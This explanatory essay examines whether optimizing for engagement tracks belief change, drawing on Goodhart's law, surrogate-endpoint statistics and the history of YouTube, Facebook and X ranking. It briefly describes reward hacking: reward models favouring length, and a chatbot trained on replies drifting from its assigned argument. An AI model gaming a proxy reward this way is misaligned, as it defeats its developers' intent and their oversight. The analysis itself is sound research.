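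An estimate of how closely engagement tracks belief change can be wrong if the same people supply both measurements. By chance, some messages will go to groups with more supporters of the cause, who may both click more and report more favorable views. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that this kind of shared error makes pairs of metrics look strongly related even across fake experiments that changed nothing. One remedy is to split each group at random and measure engagement in one half and belief in the other.

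### What happens at the extremes

The most engaging message out of 1,000 is unusual by definition, so a campaign has few similar messages for checking whether the correlation still holds. Assuming normality hides this problem because it applies the average relationship even to the most engaging messages.

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that how badly a measure fails as a target depends on the errors in it. The paper models the measure as the true goal plus an error independent of that goal, and examines what happens among the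 highest-scoring options.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens only very slowly toward the top. But errors can also be heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than on a bell curve. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative among the highest scores, and raising the score further does harm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the related result that when errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, options with extremely high scores are on average no better than options picked at random, because such scores almost always result from very large errors.

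For example, suppose that one video in a thousand contains a stunt that gets it far more views than any video without one, but doesn't make its argument better or worse. A batch of 12 videos will include a stunt about 1% of the time, a batch of 1,000 will include one 63% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 almost always will. Whenever the batch includes a stunt, a video with a stunt is selected, and the expected gain in persuasion is zero. At *r* = 0.1 among the ordinary videos, the gain from 1,000 candidates falls from 0.32 points to about 0.12, and the gain from 10,000 nearly disappears. If stunts also distract people from the argument, selecting from a large enough batch is worse than choosing at random.

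View counts are very uneven, as they were in Tucker's sample, but that doesn't prove that the top videos are unpersuasive. Ranking videos by views or by the logarithm of views gives the same winner, so we need to know how the winner got its views. Heavy tails also aren't inevitable. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But those models predict which answers people prefer, and engagement may behave differently.

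*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, calls the loss from an imperfect correlation "regressional Goodhart" and the breakdown of the correlation outside the usual range "extremal Goodhart". A developer can allow for the regressional kind with the formula above. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in ordinary messages. Training a model carries more of this risk than choosing messages from a list, since a model can learn to write messages unlike any in the data.

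### Influence per person and in total

So far the gain has been in persuasion per viewer, but engagement may also bring in more viewers. A version of a message that reaches 1,000 people and persuades 2% of them changes 20 minds, while one that reaches 5,000 and persuades 0.6% changes 30. The second version is less than a third as persuasive per person, but it changes more minds as long as it reaches more than about 3,300 people.

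Engagement can therefore be worth optimizing even when it correlates negatively with persuasiveness, provided that reach grows faster than persuasiveness falls, which may well happen on a feed that ranks by engagement. The calculation assumes that the message has the same effect on the additional viewers. If viewers mainly share it with friends who already agree, there will be fewer people to persuade among the extra 4,000, so the campaign needs to measure the 0.6% among those the message reaches.

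Extra reach also can't make up for a message that moves people the wrong way. If a message loses the support of 0.2% of viewers on average, showing it to 5,000 people instead of 1,000 loses ten supporters instead of two. When the audience size is fixed, as when a campaign has paid to show an ad to a set number of people, only the effect per person matters.

### Why engagement and belief might be related

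A correlation between engagement and belief change in past data doesn't show what will happen to beliefs once a system starts increasing engagement. That depends on what causes the correlation, and there are several possible causes.

People have to notice an argument before it can persuade them. Suppose 20% of viewers watch an ad long enough to hear its argument, and 5% of those change their minds. The ad then changes the minds of 1% of all viewers, and doubling the share who hear the argument would double the effect. Optimizing for attention helps until everyone has heard the argument, but keeping them longer after that adds nothing. A system rewarded for watch time might also delay the argument to keep people waiting, so watch time could go up while fewer people hear the argument.

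Engagement and belief can also share a cause. Clear writing, for instance, may make people more likely both to finish an article and to accept what it says. A feed that picks from existing articles by how many people finish them will tend to pick clear ones, but a system that writes its own articles can find ways to keep people reading that don't make the writing clearer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favor length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

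Belief change sometimes comes before engagement. If a video convinces someone that a congestion charge is a good idea, they may follow the campaign, share its posts and come back for more. Optimizing for later engagement then rewards persuasion, but only persuasion that makes people more active. An argument that convinces people the question is settled might change just as many minds while giving them no reason to return. The reward also arrives late, because the person has to come back first.

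Finally, engagement and belief change may be unrelated. Messages chosen for engagement would then be no more or less persuasive than average. But optimizing for engagement can still make the two conflict, because time and space are limited. For example, a thirty-second ad that spends ten more seconds on spectacle has ten fewer for the argument.

### When a fast measure can replace a slow one

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumors shrink, because waiting to see how long patients live would take years. They call the fast measure a surrogate. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate should account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

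*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

Here *W* is the treatment, *Y* is the outcome, *S* is the surrogate, and *X* is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means that *W* and *Y* are statistically independent, given *S* and *X*.

Engagement will often fail this condition. One person might spend a minute reading a strong argument for a congestion charge while another spends a minute reading a strong argument against it. Their reading times are identical, but knowing which argument each person read would still help a lot in predicting how their beliefs changed. Donati and Song's viewing times failed in the same way, since they were about the same for the harmless comments as for the damaging ones.

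A combination of signals may come closer than any single one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome, using two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures but ends too early to see the outcome. The other contains the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

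1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures and people's prior characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index in the treated group with the average in the comparison group.

With a linear model, this means multiplying each short-term effect by a coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that in past data, people who clicked on an article about the congestion charge were 4 points more supportive a month later than otherwise similar people, and each additional minute of reading was associated with 1 more point of support (both figures are invented). A new article raises the share of people who click by 5 percentage points and average reading time by 0.2 minutes. The index predicts a durable belief change of 0.05 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4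 points.

This prediction is right only under three assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random given what researchers know about people. The short-term measures must meet Prentice's condition. And people with the same short-term measures and characteristics must have the same average outcome in both datasets. Researchers can't use the combined data to check whether these assumptions hold, because no one in the data has both a recorded treatment and a recorded outcome. In the example, the 4 points might arise only because supporters of the charge are more likely to click.

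Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that has learned from running informative ads that people who click tend to buy. If it then runs a clickbait ad, clicks will rise but interest in the product won't, so an index based on clicks will overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index would probably reduce the error.

The method can work well when the short-term measures are close to the outcome. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training program in California. They combined only the first six quarters of data for participants in Riverside with data from three other places, and their estimates were close to the program's actual effect on employment over nine years. But clicks don't measure early belief the way those six quarters of data measured early employment.

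Evidence from technology companies supports the same conclusion. Sigerson and colleagues summarize a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who said that the short-run effect on a metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-run effect on that metric. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. These findings concern business metrics such as retention, so they are not direct evidence about belief. By analogy, though, belief change measured right away is probably the best quick predictor of lasting belief change.

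One workshop participant described how a good surrogate can stop predicting the outcome it stands in for. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement after 7 days also raised it after 60. A team that wants a higher 7-day number could start sending users a notification every 7 days. The number would go up, but the team would have no reason to expect 60-day engagement to rise with it.

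### How a better score can come with a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, doctors once thought that a drug to suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths, because patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the drug reduced irregular heartbeats, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

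The same thing can happen with comments on a political post. In this invented example, a campaign shows a plain post to one random group and a provocative post to another, then asks everyone to rate their support from 0 to 100.

| | Plain post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| People who comment | 10% | 20% |
| Average support among commenters | 60 | 55 |
| Average support among everyone else | 50 | 45 |
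| Average support overall | 51 | 47 |

In both groups, commenters are ten points more supportive than everyone else. A campaign that knew only this would expect doubling the comments to raise average support by one point, from 51 to 52. Instead, average support is 47, four points lower than with the plain post, because the provocative tone lowers everyone's support by five points.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise. The treatment can affect the outcome directly, in the opposite direction to its effect through the surrogate, as in this example. Something else can influence both the surrogate and the outcome, as when people who already support a cause are also more likely to comment. Or the treatment can improve the surrogate for some people and the outcome for others. A provocative post might get existing supporters to comment more while driving away undecided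 people.

A stronger correlation doesn't rule any of this out. *Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that the paradox is possible even when the surrogate causes a better outcome and meets several of the standard statistical definitions of a good surrogate. A campaign can be sure of the direction only if it measures belief for at least some of its messages.

### Engagement doesn't specify a position

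Even if engagement correlated perfectly with persuasive power, training on it would not steer a system toward promoting any particular belief. Suppose 500 messages argue for the congestion charge and 500 argue against it, and the most engaging messages on each side are also the most convincing. A system that picks the most engaging message will probably pick a strong argument, but the argument is as likely to be against the charge as for it. Averaged over many choices, support for the charge doesn't change. In terms of the formula, engagement correlates with how far a message moves people but has zero correlation with how far it moves them toward the charge.

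A feed that chooses separately for each user could still have undirected influence. If supporters engage more with arguments for the charge and opponents with arguments against it, each group will see more arguments for its own side, and their views may move further apart. If one side's messages happen to be more engaging, perhaps because they are angrier, average opinion will move toward that side.

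When every candidate message argues for the charge, the formula applies with *r* measured among those messages. The result is directed persuasion, even though the reward does not refer to the charge.

That works for a fixed set of advertisements, because their position can't change. It is less reliable for a chatbot that writes its own messages. A developer could instruct the chatbot to argue for the charge and train it to get as many replies as possible. But if users who oppose the charge reply more to a chatbot that agrees with them, training would reward it for dropping the argument. To prevent that, the developer would have to check that each message still argues for the charge, or reward belief change directly.

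## What happened when YouTube, Facebook and others optimized for engagement?

Recommender systems, the software that picks videos and orders feeds, have learned from engagement since at least 2011, so there is a long record of what this kind of training does. Training on engagement does get people to use a product more. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues list several similar results, and platform staff at their workshop said the drops in use lasted for months or years. But YouTube and Facebook also found that their metrics rewarded things they hadn't meant to reward, and they replaced or patched those metrics several times.

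### YouTube drops clicks for watch time

In 2011, YouTube trained its recommendation system to maximize video views, which in practice meant clicks. Views rose, but many viewers were hopping from one video to the next without finishing any. As Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge, explained in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would give up and try another video, and the system would count each of these clicks as a success.

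On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the main basis for its recommendations. The new system favored videos that increased total viewing, including what people watched afterward. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, but the number of visitors held steady, and by May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Some creators lost their income. One, whose videos were misleading by Goodrow's account, phoned Goodrow to say he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

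The increase in watch time is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because a system that maximizes watch time should raise it. Steady visitor numbers are better evidence, and so is the long-term increase in retention that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said it wanted people to watch longer because this was a sign that they were happier with what they found and because it created more opportunities for revenue.

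### Tabloid videos and star ratings

Optimizing for watch time also had the side effect of leading creators to pad their videos, a former employee of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter recalls in Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022). YouTube had warned creators in 2012 that padding might backfire because viewers get bored, but apparently it worked often enough that creators did it anyway.

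By 2015, sensational, tabloid-style videos were appearing on people's YouTube homepages, and YouTube began ranking them lower. Total watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from an account Goodrow gave for a 2017 book. In a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months and didn't mention the initial loss.

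A team that decided after the usual week or two of testing would probably have seen only the loss. Decisions at Netflix after two weeks almost always matched those after two months, so such reversals may be rare. But they matter a lot for content that people click on and later regret, because short tests tend to favor it.

YouTube's other fix was to survey viewers. Goodrow, who wrote the later post, admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. To separate the two kinds of viewing, YouTube asks a sample of users to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never fill out a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given. It checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

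Such predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers. One person's answer to one question is noisy, so the predictions may correlate more strongly with how satisfied people really are. Still, a platform that ranks by predicted satisfaction is optimizing a prediction of users' answers, which are themselves only a proxy for satisfaction.

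YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone, because some viewers say they are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and the company doesn't want to recommend those. Human raters judge whether a sample of videos is inaccurate, misleading or harmful, and a model extends their judgments to the rest of the site. In 2019, YouTube began demoting the "borderline" videos this process identified, and Americans' watch time on borderline videos that came from recommendations rather than subscriptions fell by 70%. This is the closest YouTube's account comes to addressing belief, but the raters assess the videos, and nobody measures what viewers believe after watching them.

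### Facebook rewards comments and reshares

Facebook's best-known change was a response to falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares declined during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's product teams had a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and said that time spent on Facebook would probably fall.

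Facebook gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment or reshare, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the five-point reactions included the "angry" face. A post that got ten long comments from people who hated it could therefore score as high as a post that 300 people liked.

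The change mostly met its own goals. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests that August. Staff also found that posts from close friends were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful.

The trouble came from public posts. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive material was spreading while its news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Donati and Song found in their experiments with a racial justice group that comments on political posts are often objections. Facebook's formula counted such objections as meaningful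 interactions.

Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the algorithm, and parties may like to blame a platform for their own tone. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own work, writing in internal memos that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

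The effect on users' happiness is less clear. Facebook surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had gotten worse. But Cunningham and colleagues report that when the company compared users who had the new ranking with a random group who didn't, the number giving the top satisfaction rating was 0.5% higher under the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months, although Facebook had publicly given well-being as the reason for the change.

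The randomized comparison is stronger evidence about the ranking itself, since opinions of Facebook in 2018 could have worsened for many reasons. But it misses anything that affected both groups. If BuzzFeed and the Polish party made angrier posts for everyone, people with the old ranking would have seen some of them too.

### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing that boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the team's leader proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but opposed launching it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI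 impact", according to the leader's memo.

Facebook later went further with political content. In August 2021, it announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post it kept updating for four years, that tests would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares and more on predicted negative feedback. But according to an internal passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Facebook removed "all weight" that raised a civic post because someone was likely to comment on it or share it. People in the tests said they saw less content that they didn't find valuable, and Facebook adopted the change worldwide in July 2022.

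In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board had chosen the much more drastic step of demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible. Views of established news outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the change, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted on Election Law Blog. An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion had a "high and inefficient cost" (The Washington Times, 2023), and Facebook retreated to the milder version.

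Smaller fixes seem to have worked better. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added a prediction of whether users would call a political post "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it trained a model on clicks on the small X that hides a post. Ranking with that model reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10% and raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3%. Cunningham and colleagues found both results in leaked internal documents. Neither test shows whether anyone's opinions changed.

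### Gains after a month, losses after two years

Another Facebook experiment shows how long an engagement metric can be misleading. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. The most important filters were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, the group with fewer filters was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than everyone else, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say by how much.

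Their workshop participants often found negative correlations between engagement and quality, especially for political and health content. Facebook's surveys suggest that the relationship was worst among posts with very high reach, particularly the top 1–2%. Users called a smaller share of these posts "good for the world" and a larger share "bad for the world" than average. This resembles the extremal version of Goodhart's law, in which a measure fails at its highest values. YouTube disputes that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. But an average over all uploads doesn't show what happens among the few items that a ranking system selects.

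One explanation for the delayed loss is that people act on impulse in the short run and on reflection in the long run. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this and compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl might want more chips or might want the host to take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how many chips the guest ate.

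In the model, a user views items one at a time:

1. With probability *p*, an item is so tempting that the user goes on to the next one without thinking.
2. Otherwise the user stops to think, and leaves if they have had enough.
3. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the user still wants more. While they do, each item is worth *v* to them on average. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing.
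4. Every item also costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

The expected length of a session, and what the user gains from it overall, are then

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the items they kept viewing on impulse. The user's reflective side also decides whether to open the app. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

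Suppose that *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5 (the numbers here are invented).

| Change to the content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.833 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting than that | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
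| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that saw sessions grow from 10 items to 15 couldn't tell whether the user was gaining 7.5 points of benefit or none. If the platform can only make content more tempting, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no benefit. If it then makes content slightly more tempting, the user quits entirely, and the company sees a sudden loss after a run of successful tests.

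In this model, making content more tempting helps the user at first if more tempting items are also somewhat more valuable. Suppose *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The user's net value then grows from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.9, where sessions are longest.

Return visits contain information that session length lacks, because a user's reflective side decides whether to come back. But one user's return visits show only whether the platform's net value to that user is above zero. With many users, a more tempting feed would first drive away those who were gaining least. If users also took a while to notice how much they were gaining, the result would look like Facebook's experiment. This delay is added to the model, which assumes that users know from the start what a visit is worth. The model also assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the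 failure comes from misreading their behavior and doesn't require greed.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether engagement matches people's considered preferences. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

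| Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after the tweet | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people very slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the latest tweets. For politics they preferred the latest tweets, even though Twitter's experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, but this comparison shows that the algorithm added anger beyond what people's choice of accounts would have produced.

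Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between them. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to draw from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a real system with millions of posts might do better. On this evidence, though, rewarding a feed for satisfaction would remove content that annoys people without making the feed less one-sided.

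The −0.17 in the table is the closest this history comes to a measured effect of engagement ranking on attitudes, but it is weak evidence of belief change. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel immediately after reading it, rather than giving their opinion of the other party before and after. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### What the platforms rank on now

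YouTube still uses both viewer behavior and surveys. In 2025, Todd Beaupré of YouTube described measuring satisfaction as an attempt to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do, and Search Engine Journal reported that click-through rate and watch time remain important. Of the major platforms, YouTube has made the most public use of viewers' stated opinions of what they watched.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has partly reversed its fixes for political content. In January 2025, it announced that it would show users more political posts from the people and pages they follow, chosen using signals such as likes and views (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, confirms that Meta will treat political posts more like any others. Meta lists likes, comments and reshares among the signals it learns from for the Facebook feed in general,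 but without their weights it is impossible to know how far comments and shares have regained their old influence on political posts.

X has moved further toward pure engagement. In April 2023, when it was still Twitter, it ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. The code it published in 2026 predicts fifteen actions, none of them an answer to a survey. Users can still object through "not interested" and the other negative actions. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

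### Time-spent goals in court

Lawsuits over harm to children have made some of Meta's internal targets public. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out to increase time spent by double-digit percentages, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, lawyers for several states produced a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes that email and an internal study of how well the app retained children aged about 10 to 12.

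In a recorded deposition, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals, and said the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). But jurors in Los Angeles saw later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, Daily Journal reported. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that this assumption can fail.

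According to MLex (2026), a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that Instagram's algorithm isn't tuned to maximize time spent, because doing so would make its ads less lucrative. That can be true even if the milestones were real goals, because a company can use time spent to decide which ranking changes to keep without including it in the ranking formula. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that platforms often tie employees' performance reviews and incentives to engagement, so pressure to increase engagement can come from how staff are managed as well as from code.

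Fortune (2026) reported that the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Meta ended the Oakland trial by agreeing to settle for about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The cases concerned compulsive use and child safety. The targets reporters described from them were for how long people stay and whether they return, not what they think.

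### Was belief ever a target?

Many of the fixes followed the same pattern. A company optimized something it could measure within seconds, noticed that users were getting a worse product, and added a signal that better predicted whether they would come back or say they were satisfied. Examples include YouTube's switch to watch time, its demotion of tabloid videos, and Facebook's filters against clickbait.

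Political hostility fits this pattern less well. *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay by Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author, distinguishes low-quality content such as clickbait and scams, which drives people away over time, from "sensitive" content such as hate speech and partisan attacks, which often keeps them coming back. Platforms that asked users about sensitive content often found, to their disappointment, that users felt fairly positive about it. Milli and colleagues' results partly support this. People didn't want the political tweets that the algorithm chose, but the tweets they did want still attacked the other side. A company that optimized perfectly for retention or satisfaction might therefore leave much of the hostility in place.

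Companies also acted on it for other reasons, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press, but these repairs were less stable. Facebook's leaders chose its harshest demotion of politics because they were tired of accusations of bias, and the company dropped it when users objected. The milder version lasted until the policy changed in 2025. Zuckerberg's condition on the reshare fix protected MSI, an engagement metric, which also counts against the idea that retention always comes first.

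None of these changes rewarded a system for changing people's beliefs. The closest was a survey question about whether posts helped users understand political issues, which Facebook used to check its model of the hide button. Companies have also surveyed users about well-being and other broad attitudes after large changes to ranking, but Facebook staff found that even users' opinions of Facebook were often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. Surveys that can barely detect the effect of a major change to the feed would not work for scoring individual posts.

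Leaked files and trial exhibits are a biased sample, since whistleblowers and lawyers choose them to show harm. They also mostly concern feeds rather than advertising, where customers may well be paying to change minds. So a company could have optimized for belief change without the public knowing. This would be hard to hide, though, because the company would have to pick topics in advance and regularly survey many users about them.

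An algorithm can influence beliefs without being optimized to change them. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions, not only their tone, to do better under its 2018 ranking algorithm. If that is true, the algorithm affected the choices available to voters, including those who had never used Facebook. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect this effect, because the comparison group has the same parties to choose from.

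## Have engagement-ranked feeds changed what their users believe?

Critics often blame engagement-based ranking for political polarization, and researchers have tested this by changing what random groups of users see in their feeds. The largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, found no change in political attitudes, even among people who spent much less time on the platforms. A later experiment on X found that turning the ranked feed on changed some opinions, but turning it off didn't change them back.

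### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments. In the best known, Guess and colleagues (2023) showed a random group of users the newest posts first, while everyone else kept the ranked feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October through December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

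In this experiment, the chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 20% and changed what people saw. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that Facebook users with the chronological feed saw 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. But after three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarization on the issues, or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* quotes the researchers as finding no detectable change in "offline behavior" either.

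A chronological feed may be a poor comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that it isn't a reasonable alternative to ranking, because people like its content less and see more untrustworthy material. Switching to a chronological feed also changes several things at once, and their effects could cancel out. For example, people might become less hostile to the other party because they see fewer uncivil posts, but more hostile because they see more untrustworthy ones.

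In one of two narrower experiments in the series, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half, and people clicked and reacted less. Their political attitudes didn't change, but they knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that they knew less because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Knowing a fact is a kind of belief, so resharing did affect what people believed, and on average it made them better informed.

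The other experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme in "echo chambers". Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users from September 24 to December 23. For a random half, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such sources then supplied 36% of what these users saw, versus 54% in the comparison group. The demotion had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

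One likely reason is that Facebook feeds contain little politics. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up about 7% of what the median American user saw. People also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. Another reason is that opinions are hard to change during a presidential election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, reports an experiment with almost 63,000 users. Removing political ads, which are written to persuade, from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarization, opinions of the candidates or turnout.

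The experiments may also have been too short to reverse any effect Facebook had already had on participants' opinions. Most had presumably used its ranked feed for years, and the experiments removed it for only three months. Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing exposure to like-minded posts might have more effect than reducing it, but they chose not to test an increase for ethical reasons.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

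In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so researchers could study how the ranked feed affected people who didn't already use it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment without X's involvement, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

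The 4,965 people who finished the study fall into four groups:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
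| Have a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

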